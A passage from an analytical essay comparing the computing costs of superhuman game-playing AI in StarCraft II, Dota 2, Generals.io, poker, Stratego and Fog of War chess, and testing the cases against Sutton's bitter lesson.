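ROA-Star had the most thorough test. Three professionals each played 20 games against it, with breaks to watch replays and look for weaknesses, and two of them chose to be paid by result. It won 12–8 against Cyan and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, winning one 2–0 and losing the other 2–1. Its speed of action was limited, and it averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute. Its overall record of 35–30 is consistent with an even contest, and its win rate fell over the 20 games as the three professionals learned how it played. It is therefore better described as a professional-level agent for one match-up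 on one map than as superhuman, the term Huang and colleagues use.

StarCraft researchers have since studied other questions too. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for instance, uses language models to adjust a StarCraft II policy in real time.

### What replaced the missing computation

Han and colleagues first tried a small copy of AlphaStar's league, which processed training data at a thirtieth of the original speed, but it failed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the exploiters found too few other strategies to force it to improve.

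The team replaced some of the missing exploration with human knowledge. It trained six specialised starting agents on replays featuring a particular unit or strategy, so that exploiters began with different styles. It also wrote a few rules for the main agent, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. A human player learns this from the game's instructions, but an agent learning by trial and error may make the relevant choice only once in thousands of steps.

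AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play worked poorly for TStarBot-X, because its imitation agent was weak and staying close to it held the main agent back. For the last 15 days of training, the team added a penalty for moving too far from how the main agent had played about 12 hours earlier, and the agent improved noticeably faster.

ROA-Star gave its exploiters more specific tasks. Some practised openings that already worked well for the main agent, and others practised openings that the main agent had barely learned to execute. The agent also learned to predict what the opponent was building out of sight, and received a reward when scouting improved the prediction. Huang and colleagues compared ROA-Star with their own copy of AlphaStar, training both on the same hardware for ten days. Against its toughest opponent, the copy's main agent won 1% of its games and ROA-Star's won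 44%. This is good evidence that better algorithms can make an agent more robust without more computation, although the copy had far less training than the original AlphaStar.

The copy's exploiters also became less able to beat its main agent as training went on, so some of AlphaStar's computation may have gone to exploiters that no longer helped its main agents improve much. Huang and colleagues found a related weakness in AlphaStar's public games, where Grandmasters beat it easily with a "cannon rush", an early attack that places defensive turrets in the enemy's base.

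Wang and colleagues found that SCC could learn from a small amount of human data. Agents that imitated 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games all reached a peak win rate of just over 70% against the elite bot. At that stage, player skill mattered more than the number of games, and a set of 17,173 games from higher-rated players raised the peak to about 85%. The largest set helped only when the team also increased the batch size.

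### Team battle games

Dota 2 and Tencent's Honor of Kings are multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) games, in which two teams of heroes attack each other's bases. GamesBeat's *Tencent Honor of Kings AI* reports that one of Tencent's agents won 99.81% of 2,100 public matches. Against the professional player eStarPro.Cat, it averaged five kills and 1.33 deaths per game.

That agent played one against one, with eight heroes, so it did not have to coordinate a team. It is closer to OpenAI's early one-against-one program than to OpenAI Five. It also played a different game, so its result can't show how much computing power OpenAI Five should have needed.

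The best-documented repeat of the Dota 2 result is OpenAI's own Rerun. It met most of the standard with about a fifth of the original computation, but the same team trained it, and it never played OG.

### Generals.io

The recent strategy-game agent that needed the least computing power plays Generals.io, a simpler game. Each player starts with one grid cell, called the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Every other turn, the general and any captured castles each produce one unit. Every 50 turns, each ordinary cell a player owns also gains one. On each turn, a player can send half of a cell's units, or all but one, to a neighbouring cell. Opposing armies cancel one for one. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and army.

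This leaves room for feints, scouting and decisions about when to expand, but the game is much simpler than StarCraft. There is only one type of unit and nothing to research. The largest ranked map has 529 cells with nine options each, or 4,761 choices before excluding illegal moves, while StarCraft has about 10^26 choices. Self-play games average about 730 turns, compared with thousands of actions in StarCraft.

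Straka and colleagues used PPO to train a 15-million-parameter network for seven days on four H200 GPUs. Both sides always used the current policy, with no league or pool of older opponents. Training used no human games, and the only rewards were +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

An untrained policy almost never finds a distant general by chance, so training began with the generals only two to six cells apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of test games against random play, the system increased the distance, until it reached 17 to 28 cells. Training also included an entropy bonus.

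The finished agent played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder between April and June 2026, won 82.5% of them, and came first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67. Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to find a reliable counter-strategy and still lost 74% of them, which is far stronger evidence of robustness than SCC's four games. The agent's 32–18 win over shimatetsu is less certain, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.032.

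These results can fairly be called superhuman, but the human standard is lower in Generals.io than in StarCraft. Generals.io has several thousand active players, while StarCraft has had professional tournaments for decades. Some of the agent's advantage may also be speed, since it chooses a move in about 32 milliseconds and can act on every half-second turn without tiring.

The training methods had different effects:

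- **Parameter averaging.** The deployed network was a running average over roughly the last thousand training rounds. Early on, the average was weaker because it still contained poor parameters. After 4,000 rounds it beat the latest network at every checkpoint of three large runs, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games. The lead had shrunk to 32 points by round 39,000.
- **Sample filtering.** The agent filtered its moves much as Ataraxos did, keeping a quarter of them. A round took 9 seconds instead of 20. In 24-hour tests, versions that kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the moves ended 150 to 250 points ahead of unfiltered training. At equal numbers of games, the settings learned about equally fast, so the gain came mostly from cheaper rounds.
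- **Reward shaping.** Adding rewards for having more land and a larger army than the opponent gave a lead of 150 points after 24 hours, but only 90 after 48. In two of the four pairs of runs, the lead had disappeared by then.

The last result suggests that hand-designed rewards can save computation early in training, as they did in Dota 2, but are not necessary for strong play. Averaging network parameters serves a similar purpose to CFR's average strategy, but it is not the same as averaging strategies and is not guaranteed to approach equilibrium.

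Straka and colleagues' agent shows that a superhuman player of this game can be trained without a league. They didn't train a league for comparison, so one might still have made the agent stronger or harder to exploit. The result also doesn't show whether AlphaStar needed a league, because StarCraft has many more strategies to discover.

The final run used 672 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The reported experiments used 3,550 GPU-hours in total, about five times as many.

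### Where the savings came from

A later agent can cost less because chips are cheaper, the simulator is faster, it learns from fewer games, it starts with more human knowledge, or it does less. ROA-Star is the best case for separating these causes, because Huang and colleagues reported its hardware and the number of training steps. Each of its four agents used 64 GPUs and 4,600 CPU cores for 50 days:

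- GPUs: 4 × 64 × 1,200 hours × $1.50 = $461,000
- CPUs: 4 × 4,600 × 1,200 hours × $0.0116 = $256,000

The total is about $717,000. AlphaStar cost $3.9 million, but that covered three races, so the fairer comparison is with a third of the cost, about $1.3 million.

ROA-Star's main agent trained for 44 billion steps, 4.3 times fewer than the roughly 190 billion for AlphaStar's. ROA-Star cost 2.4 times the roughly $300,000 it would have cost if the price had fallen in proportion to the steps, so each step was more expensive than AlphaStar's.

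| Difference from AlphaStar | Effect on cost |
|---|---|
| One race instead of three | 3 times lower |
| Fewer steps per agent | 4.3 times lower |
| Higher cost per step | 2.4 times higher |
| Overall | 5.4 times lower |

Neither newer chips nor the simulator drove this saving. ROA-Star used V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017, and both teams ran Blizzard's game on CPUs. ROA-Star's CPU time was more than a third of AlphaStar's total, partly because its CPUs also ran the networks that chose moves, which AlphaStar ran on TPUs.

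The estimate depends heavily on the price assumed for a V100. At $3 an hour instead of $1.50, ROA-Star would have cost $1.2 million, almost as much as AlphaStar cost for one race. Huang and colleagues' claim that they used "orders of magnitude" fewer resources is therefore hard to defend in a like-for-like comparison.

Even the reduction in steps isn't all due to better learning. AlphaStar had to learn to play against three races on four maps, and ROA-Star against one race on one map. If the narrower task alone cut the necessary practice by a factor of three, better learning would account for only a factor of 1.4. Measuring the contribution of better learning would require training both agents on the same task, either AlphaStar's or ROA-Star's, until they were equally strong.

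SCC may have saved more. At 800 steps per second, its longest-trained agent collected about 4 billion steps in 58 days, while an AlphaStar agent, which used each step twice, collected roughly 95 billion. That is a 24-fold reduction, but it can't be converted into dollars without a GPU count. SCC also had the same narrow task as the others. After training, it won at least 96% of its games against built-in bots when it faced other races or played on other maps, so its skills carried over. But those bots are too weak to show how it would have done against professionals under the same conditions.

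The contribution of human data is the hardest to estimate. All the StarCraft agents that reached professional level began by imitating people, and none of the teams trained an equally strong agent without imitation.

Straka and colleagues' new simulator for the strategy game Generals.io runs 42.8 million frames per second on one GPU, about 4,900 times as many as its predecessor ran on a 64-thread computer. Better software made the simulator 78 times faster on the 64-thread computer, and moving it to the GPU made it another 63 times faster.

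The faster simulator cut the cost of the run by only about a third, not 4,900-fold. Each GPU trained on only about 17,000 frames per second, because running and updating the network took nearly all the time. The final agent needed about 40 billion frames. At its measured top speed, the old simulator would have taken 52 days on that computer to produce them, or about 80,000 thread-hours. At 1.16 cents per thread-hour, that would have added about $900 to the $2,000 GPU bill. The faster simulator also let the run finish within a week without coordinating several computers.

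The savings from a faster StarCraft simulator would be similarly limited. CPUs made up about 36% of ROA-Star's estimated cost, so even a free simulator couldn't have cut the total by more than that. The Generals.io agent was cheap largely because it needed a small network and relatively little play. Its 40 billion frames are equivalent to about 630 years of real-time games, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five. Nobody has trained the same agent on both games, so we can't tell how much of that 70-fold difference comes from an easier game and how much from better learning.

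## Is poker cheap because of the game or because of the algorithms?

Superhuman poker AI may need relatively little computing power because poker's structure makes it easy for computers, or because researchers found better algorithms. If structure is the reason, general learning methods should also need little computing power in poker, and methods designed for poker should fail in games with a different structure. If algorithms are the reason, older methods should need far more computing power than newer ones on the same game, and better methods should reduce the computing power needed for other games too.

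### How the games differ

The table compares the features most likely to affect how much computing power an AI needs. "Private states" are the secret situations a player could be in, given what everyone can see.

| Feature | No-limit hold'em | Stratego | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private states per player | 1,326 | over 10^33 | too many to list | too many to list |
| Decisions per player per game | a few per hand | about 640 | thousands | about 20,000 |
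| Actions per decision | up to about 20,000 | dozens | about 10^26 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Simulator speed | 14 million states per second on one core | about 10 million moves per second (design target) | about 6 decisions per second per core | 4 to 9 decisions per hero per second per CPU |
| Rules known exactly | yes | yes | only by running the game | only by running the game |
| Real-time play | no | no | yes | yes |

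The hold'em speed comes from Zinkevich and colleagues' 2007 program. The esports speeds are training rates divided by the number of processors, so they include any time the game spent waiting for the network. Even so, the gap is around a millionfold. A faster simulator helps only until the network becomes the slowest part, as happened with Generals.io, but StarCraft II and Dota 2 are far from that point.

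Real-time play also rules out slow search. Pluribus took 1 to 33 seconds per search, and OpenAI Five would have made about 8 to 250 decisions in that time.

### Why the number of game states misleads

The number of states alone does not determine how much computing power a poker program needs. No-limit hold'em has about 10^160 information sets, compared with 3 × 10^14 for limit hold'em, yet Modicum trained for no-limit in 700 core-hours, while Cepheus needed 7.9 million for limit. Part of the difference is that Cepheus came close to perfect play, while Modicum only had to beat other programs.

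The other reason is that most of the extra states in no-limit barely differ. Bets of 500 and 501 chips lead to separate information sets, but the best reply to each is almost the same. If three bets in a row could each be any of 20,000 sizes, there would be 8 trillion sequences, compared with 125 for five sizes. *Student of Games* used only four or five actions per decision in poker and still beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g.

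StarCraft's 10^26 possible actions also include near-duplicates, such as sending a unit to either of two neighbouring points. But a StarCraft player still makes many distinct choices whose effects may not appear until thousands of actions later. The number of hidden possibilities, the number of decisions before the result and the computation needed to simulate each decision predict the computing power needed for training better than the number of states does.

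### Why 1,326 hands make search affordable

For each player, a poker search keeps a list of the probability of every possible hand. Brown and Sandholm started each of Pluribus's 1,326 probabilities at 1/1,326 and updated them after each betting round. The list never grows, because every action in poker is public. Once all five shared cards are dealt, only 1,081 hands remain possible.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) formalizes this advantage for games between teams. If all actions are public and each player's only private information is which of t types they have, the paper's measure of how hard a team's strategies are to represent is at most n × t, where n is the size of the larger team. For teams of two in hold'em, the limit is 2,652.

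Two players' hands can combine in 1,326 × 1,225 ways, or about 1.6 million, but a program doesn't have to check each pair. Only the ranking of the hands matters at showdown, so the program can sort them from weakest to strongest and keep a running total of the opponent's probabilities. One pass through the 1,326 hands, with a correction for hands that share a card, gives every hand's chance of winning, so the work grows with the number of hands instead of the number of pairs.

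This shortcut matters even more with six players, whose hands can combine in about 1.5 × 10^18 ways. Pluribus stored only 7,956 probabilities, in six lists. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) write in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that Pluribus would not have been feasible without such poker-specific optimisations.

Stratego has too many possible arrangements of pieces, 10^33, for such a list. A processor doing 10^15 operations per second would need about 32 billion years to perform one operation on each, and CFR makes hundreds of passes. A neural network doesn't solve the problem if it still needs the whole list. Brown and colleagues point out that a network like DeepStack's takes more than 2,000 numbers as input for hold'em and outputs more than 1,000. The Stratego equivalent would need at least 10^33 of each. Sorting doesn't help either, because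 an arrangement's value depends on where every piece stands, not on a single ranking.

### Taking poker's methods to another game

Fog of War chess is a good test of whether poker's methods can work elsewhere. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Because moves are hidden, the number of positions that are possible from one player's view can grow during play, and Zhang and Sandholm calculate that it can exceed a billion.

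Poker-style search would have to cover even more positions, because it would also need those the opponent might consider possible, those the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show that this set can exceed 10^18 positions. Six-player hold'em has about as many combinations of hands, but unlike those combinations, the positions in Fog of War chess can't be reduced to a few short lists, because each side's moves affect what the other side sees and where its pieces can go.

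Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, avoids the full set:

1. It lists every position consistent with what it has observed, an average of about 17,000 in their tests.
2. It samples a few hundred of these and builds a game tree from them and its previous search. It leaves out positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks.
3. It solves the tree with a recent version of CFR and keeps extending it until time runs out. Stockfish, a standard chess program, evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree.

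Obscuro ran on a six-core desktop computer and beat the top-ranked human player 16–4. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Two evenly matched players would produce a score at least this lopsided, in either direction, in about one of every 85 such matches.

This result is a problem for the structure hypothesis. Poker's search fails in Fog of War chess in its original form, as the hypothesis predicts, but a modified version works, although it loses the theoretical guarantee. The result doesn't fully support the algorithm hypothesis either, because much of Obscuro's strength came from ordinary chess. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the program scored only 18% against the full version, though it still scored 55% against the best earlier program. Obscuro's hardware doesn't reflect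 the resources used to develop Stockfish, and no comparable evaluation existed for StarCraft. Obscuro must also be able to list every possible position, which rules out Stratego.

*Student of Games* is a second test, since it applied CFR-based search to chess and Go as well as poker. One version, trained with a similar amount of hardware to AlphaZero, won only 2 of 400 games of Go against it. Its designers suggest that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden, and that the weaker results come from their system's generality. Much of the computation in a method built for hidden information is wasted in Go.

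### Method against game

The grid shows the evidence by method and game, using the costs estimated earlier. A dash means no known result at full scale.

| Method | No-limit hold'em | Fog of War chess | Stratego | StarCraft II and Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategy without search | Baby Tartanian8: 2 million core-hours, lost to Libratus | – | – | – |
| Poker search | Libratus: 15 million core-hours; Pluribus: 12,400; both beat professionals | infeasible | infeasible | – |
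| CFR search on a sample of positions | – | Obscuro: superhuman on a desktop, using Stockfish | – | – |
| Self-play learning, to 2022 | AlphaHoldem: three days on one computer, beat other programs | – | DeepNash: $3 million to $4.5 million, expert | AlphaStar: $3.9 million; OpenAI Five: $11 million to $33 million |
| Self-play learning, since 2025 | – | – | Ataraxos: under $8,000, superhuman | – |

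Comparisons within the hold'em column support the algorithm hypothesis, because the game stays the same while the amount of computation falls. Libratus and Pluribus are one example, although Pluribus played with more opponents. DeepStack and Modicum played the same two-player game, and DeepStack used at least 1,400 times as many core-hours. The main reason is that DeepStack's network had to learn equilibrium values, while Modicum needed only the values of a few good replies to one fixed strategy. Brown and colleagues estimate that computing an equilibrium in a large game takes about 1,000 times as much work as computing a best reply. DeepStack and Modicum never played each other, so some of the difference in computation could reflect a difference in strength.

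The Stratego results also support the view that poker needs little computing power because of its algorithms. Ataraxos cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash and played better, even though Stratego has no equivalent of poker's short list of possible hands. Sokota and colleagues used similar techniques for two-player Hanabi and beat the previous record with about a hundredth of the computation. But all these games have exact rules and can be simulated quickly, which may also help keep the computation low.

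Comparing games along the row for earlier self-play learning supports the structure hypothesis instead. If AlphaHoldem, which learned with a modified form of PPO, was as strong as Libratus, a general method also needed little computing power in poker, as the structure hypothesis predicts. AlphaHoldem's wins over other programs don't establish that it was as strong as Libratus.

The two most important gaps in the grid are a poker program trained by general self-play at the scale of OpenAI Five and equilibrium search in full StarCraft II. Nobody appears to have tried either. It is therefore unclear how strong such a poker program could become or whether it would remain easy to exploit. Equilibrium search may be impossible in full StarCraft II, or it may need a modification that no one has found yet.

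### Why the saving can't be split in two

One way to divide the cost gap between the game and the algorithm is to use Libratus as an intermediate step. OpenAI Five's learning cost 23,000 to 69,000 times as much as Pluribus's training. It cost 19 to 57 times as much as Libratus, which cost about 1,200 times as much as Pluribus. If the factor of 19 to 57 comes from the change of game and the factor of 1,200 from the change of algorithm, algorithms would account for about two-thirds of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

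Another route gives a different answer. Suppose we keep the game as Dota 2 and switch to Pluribus's algorithm first. This saves nothing, because the algorithm can't run there, so the whole saving comes from the later switch to poker. A third route goes through poker with general self-play learning. If AlphaHoldem is as strong as its developers' results suggest, the change of game again accounts for nearly everything. (Even the first route isn't clean, because moving from OpenAI Five to Libratus changes the method as well as the game.)

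The answer depends on which you change first, because the game and the algorithms interact. Pluribus's search is efficient because it exploits the short list of possible hands, the public betting and the fact that most hands end early. For instance, Brown and Sandholm estimate that unsafe search was about four times as fast as safe search in six-player poker, because it could skip the many hands that players always fold at once. That saving would disappear in a game where nobody folds. Likewise, a short list of possible hands saves computation only if the program uses it.

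A defender of the structure hypothesis can accept all the savings within poker and still deny that they are much evidence about other games. Modicum estimated values by playing many hands through to the end, which takes little compute when a hand lasts a few decisions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this could take much more compute in longer games. When they replaced these playouts with a small neural network in the second betting round, Modicum went from beating Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 mbb/g to losing by 11 ± 10. StarCraft II has also had no saving close to the 500-fold one in Stratego, and much of ROA-Star's fivefold saving came from playing one race instead of three.

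The best reply in favor of the algorithms is that hold'em had the same 1,326 possible hands when Claudico lost in 2015 and when Pluribus won in 2019 with less than a hundredth of the computation. The number of hands therefore can't by itself explain why poker came to need less computation. Researchers have also mistaken missing algorithms for limits of a game. DeepNash's designers did without search in Stratego, but Ataraxos later made it work. Brown and colleagues suggest that an opponent's options in Dota 2 may fall into a few broad strategies, such as which of the three lanes to choose. Their poker search uses this kind of grouping.

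That reply convincingly explains why costs fell within poker and Stratego. It explains the gap between Pluribus and the esports systems much less well, because nobody has shown that StarCraft II or Dota 2 has a structure that a cheap algorithm could exploit. For now, the low cost of Pluribus is evidence that a good algorithm can cut costs by a factor of a thousand in a game that suits it, but not that DeepMind or OpenAI could have made a similar saving in 2019.

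## Does poker contradict the bitter lesson?

Pluribus beat professionals with less than a hundredth of the computing power that Claudico had used when it lost to them, and its algorithms suit poker unusually well. This seems to conflict with a famous view of AI research. Four months before Pluribus appeared, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

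Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so researchers who want better results build in what people already know about the problem. A few years later there is far more computation, and programs that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation.

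Two of Sutton's four examples are games. Deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with self-play as well as search. His other examples are computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He doesn't discuss poker, and players can see the whole position in both chess and Go.

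People use the essay to support at least three claims. The first is a forecast that general methods will eventually overtake those that depend on human knowledge. The second is advice to researchers to work on methods that keep improving with more computation and to stop building in their own discoveries. The third, which Sutton doesn't make, is that computing power alone decides which program wins.

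### Computing power alone

The third claim is wrong. In poker, Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 after training with about 1/2,900 as many core-hours. In Stratego, Ataraxos became much stronger than DeepNash at about 1/500 of the cost.

The claim may come partly from how people summarise the essay. Michael Nielsen, for example, describes the winning methods as ones that use "brute force computation, notably search and learning". Sutton uses the phrase "brute force" only when reporting the complaints of the chess researchers who lost. His own argument is about which methods benefit from more computation, so a bad method run on a lot of hardware is not a counterexample.

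### What people built into the poker programs

The forecast is harder to test, because the result depends on how one classifies the poker programs. They would seem to contradict it if they count as human knowledge, in the form of specialised game theory, but confirm it if they count as general methods of search and learning. It helps to look at their components separately.

| Part of the poker programs | Where it came from | What later programs did |
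|---|---|---|
| CFR | General theory of games | ReBeL, Student of Games and Obscuro kept CFR or something similar; Ataraxos used reinforcement learning |
| Groups of similar hands | Designed for poker | Deep CFR replaced them with a neural network |
| Short list of bet sizes | Chosen by people | Student of Games still used four or five actions per decision |
| List of all 1,326 possible hands | A special feature of hold'em | Ataraxos samples hidden possibilities instead |

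CFR fits Sutton's description of a general method well. It starts from random play, uses no human games, and gets closer to equilibrium the longer it runs. By this standard, AlphaStar is harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument than Pluribus is, because it learned from 971,000 human games and did very badly in tests without them.

The list of possible hands looks more like the kind of thing Sutton warns against, but it helped poker researchers use search, one of his two methods. The list was short enough to make search practical. Early Go researchers, by contrast, were trying to reduce the need for search. Sutton writes that they put enormous effort into exploiting "the special features of the game", and that this work proved useless or worse once search was working at scale.

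Sutton also lists symmetries and "multiple agents" among the things that researchers should leave programs to discover. Poker programs build in both. They treat hands that differ only by swapping suits as identical, which reduces the 22,100 possible sets of three public cards to 1,755. This is a weak objection to the bitter lesson, since Sutton accepts that modern vision networks build in certain invariances, which are much the same thing. But the programs' search also keeps explicit track of what each player might hold, which does depart from his advice.

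Brown has described the poker algorithms in two ways that seem to conflict. As a doctoral student, he called them "domain-independent" in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, but in 2023 he told Imbue that the ways of using extra computation during play had been relatively specific to each game. Both descriptions are defensible, because the theory covers any two-player zero-sum game with hidden information, but the computation is practical only when there are few hidden possibilities.

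The history of poker AI fits Sutton's forecast fairly well. Hand-made parts helped at first, and later programs managed without most of them. The fit is incomplete because people still choose the bet sizes, and nobody has shown that a program trained by general self-play can match Libratus. But Sutton gives no date for "ultimately", so a specialised method that is still ahead after seven years doesn't refute him.

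A further problem is that when a specialised method has nearly solved a game, a general method can match it but can't do much better. Cepheus came within 0.986 mbb/g of perfect play at limit hold'em, so a general method with a million times as much computation could improve on it by less than 1 mbb/g. The forecast is more interesting for games like StarCraft II, where nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play.

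### Brown's reading

Brown sees poker as an example of the bitter lesson, because the breakthrough came when researchers scaled search during play and not only stored strategies. The last slide of his 2026 lecture quotes Sutton on general methods and on search and learning. Liu, who attended the lecture, draws the same lesson from both poker and Go in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*.

This reading is reasonable, but it leaves out the work needed to make search useful in poker. Go programs could search from the current position with existing methods. In poker, as the coin game showed, naive search can make a program play worse than it would with no search. Researchers had to work out how to search safely before extra computation during play helped. Sutton doesn't deny this in his essay, but he says little about how much ingenuity it can take to make a method scale.

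Brown also applies the lesson to current work. He told Latent Space in 2025 that many approaches to systems of several AI agents had been "very heuristic" and hadn't followed it. He also expects larger models to make much of today's scaffolding unnecessary. Scaffolding is the hand-written software that developers put around a language model, for instance to break a task into steps. His example is software that called older models many times to imitate reasoning. He said that once OpenAI had trained models to reason, they did better without it.

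His advice is less strict than Sutton's. He thinks such software is worth building if it improves a product now, but that it isn't worth spending six months on something that may be obsolete in six months. The same distinction applies to poker. A team that wanted to beat professionals in 2017 was right to use everything special about hold'em, but it would have wasted some of its time if it had been looking for a method that would also work in Stratego.

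Brown has also changed his mind about explicitly modeling the other players, the part of poker search that departs most clearly from Sutton's advice. He used to think that a program obviously needed such a model, but he now believes that large language models develop one by themselves as they become more capable. No experiment has tested this view in poker.

Brown is more doubtful about learning everything from scratch, without human data. According to The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he said that removing human knowledge was the dominant approach in reinforcement learning from about 2017 to 2021, after AlphaZero did better at Go without human games than its predecessor had done with them. The same approach did not work well in StarCraft, and he thinks this was probably because the game has so many possible actions. He said it might work in principle with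 a large enough network and enough training, but it isn't practical and he doesn't consider it the right path for the foreseeable future.

Learning from human games needn't conflict with Sutton's view, because it is still learning and, unlike a hand-written rule, can use more data and computation. But Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a network trained to imitate human games contains much of what people have discovered.

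Ataraxos relies on the two kinds of method that Sutton names, search and learning. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) call the combination of reinforcement learning and search "a powerful recipe". They attribute their success to finding a way to keep both methods stable when a great deal of information is hidden, rather than to more hardware. Ataraxos's training method and search are based on earlier papers that Brown co-wrote, so it owes something to poker research even though it uses none of poker's search algorithms.

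How far does the lesson extend? The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to hold. For games, Sokota and colleagues suggest one limit, which is that their approach needs a fast and accurate simulator. Brown adds another. In two-player zero-sum games, he told Latent Space, self-play converges on a strategy that won't lose on average, but outside them that strategy is no longer what you want, and self-play can produce very strange behaviour. (Even in two-player games, convergence depends on the training method, as AlphaStar's developers found.)

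### Low cost and good scaling

How much computation a method used to win doesn't show how much it would improve with more. Suppose two methods reach the following strengths (the numbers are invented).

| Units of computation | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 |
| 10 | 97 | 75 |
| 100 | 99 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 105 |

A is the better choice for budgets of 100 units or less. Sutton's forecast is about the larger budgets further down the table. Pluribus's $144 training cost is like a single entry in the first column of results, and it is compatible with either outcome.

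A poker blueprint trained on a fixed abstraction behaves like method A, because more training can't remove the losses from treating millions of different hands as identical.

Another way to use more computation is to have a language model answer a question many times and take the most common answer. According to Brown's slides, this raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts. This is because if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, extra attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Using more computation is therefore not enough to make a method scale in Sutton's sense.

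Ataraxos's search should also have a limit, since it imitates a single training update, but Sokota and colleagues' measurements don't show one yet. Increasing the time per move from 0.26 to 1.26 seconds added 49 Elo points, or about 22 per doubling, with no clear sign that the gains were shrinking. But the confidence intervals for the shortest and longest times overlap, and a fivefold range is too narrow to show much.

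They suggest that ideas from Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, could let the search benefit from unlimited computation. Obscuro relies on CFR, so if they are right, a general method might need more game theory to scale.

The network design of Ataraxos also shows how a small budget can affect the choice of method. Its network receives a summary of earlier moves. A network that learned directly from the sequence of moves guessed hidden pieces much better with the same amount of computation, but it gave no such advantage in reinforcement learning, where it was slower and needed more memory. Sokota and colleagues chose the version that worked best on a budget of a few thousand dollars, but they believe the other could produce a stronger player with a large enough budget.

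### Which scaling curves exist

In Brown and Sandholm's experiments, search greatly reduced exploitability, but its relative advantage shrank as the blueprint (the stored strategy) became more detailed. In turn hold'em, search reduced exploitability by a factor of 6.0 when the blueprint had 200 groups of hands, 5.6 when it had 2,000 and 4.9 when it had 20,000. In the simpler version of flop hold'em, the factor fell from 9.2 to 5.4 as the number of groups rose from 200 to 30,000. These results don't settle whether poker contradicts the bitter lesson. The experiments varied the detail of the blueprint and not the time spent searching, so they can't show whether search itself levels off.

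The best curve for Dota 2 comes from Rerun. With 27% more computation, its rating rose from 245 to 258 between days 33 and 42, enough for the later version to beat the earlier one in about nine games out of ten. This is good evidence that self-play with PPO hadn't reached its limit, but there is no similar curve for a competing method.

For Stratego, Sokota and colleagues plot Ataraxos's rating over its training run. The plot shows how one design improves with time over a single run, but not what a larger network or different settings would have done with ten times the budget. DeepNash can't be rerun to get a second curve, because DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that the code no longer works.

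Sutton's pattern is that human knowledge helps early and then stops mattering. The most direct test of this comes from Generals.io, where rewards for land and army size gave an agent an early lead that had shrunk considerably after two days of training. OpenAI's one-against-one Dota program did not fit this pattern. Without hand-designed rewards, it learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower standard. Neither experiment ran long enough to test Sutton's claim about the long run.

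To test Sutton's forecast properly in poker, researchers would train two programs for heads-up no-limit hold'em, one using CFR and poker search and the other using general self-play. They would train each at budgets from perhaps $100 to $1 million, tune it separately for each budget, and count the computation used during play as well as in training. They would then play the programs against each other and train further programs to exploit them. If general self-play started behind but improved faster as budgets grew, the results would support Sutton's forecast, even if self-play never became the cheaper way to beat professionals. If poker's special methods stayed ahead by the same margin at every budget, and neither program was close to perfect play, the results would be evidence against the forecast.

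## What set the speed at which AI crossed the human range

Better algorithms greatly reduced the computation needed for superhuman play in poker and Stratego. These games are also used to argue that new ideas can set how quickly AI gets from beginner level to beating the best humans. The small amount of computation used in training doesn't establish this. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute, but the research behind it took years, so progress looks much faster if you count only the training time.

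### Measuring a crossing

To measure a crossing, first choose a lower and an upper marker, such as the median player and the world champion. Then find the dates, t_L and t_U, when AI first won at least half its games against players at each level. The crossing time is t_U − t_L. If a rating system puts the two levels at s_L and s_U, the traversal speed is

(s_U − s_L) / (t_U − t_L)

Ratings measure progress near the top of a ladder better than percentiles do. An agent for Generals.io reached the top 25 in 2025, and its successor came first in 2026 on a ladder with about 14,600 players. The percentile rose by less than 0.2 points, yet the newer agent won 22 of 23 games against the older one. Straka and colleagues attribute the one loss to a connection failure.

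Most published figures give only the time AI took to cross the human range. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, found that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts and about 50 years at chess. Image classification took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. For Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts beginner level before 1987 and superhuman level in 2017.

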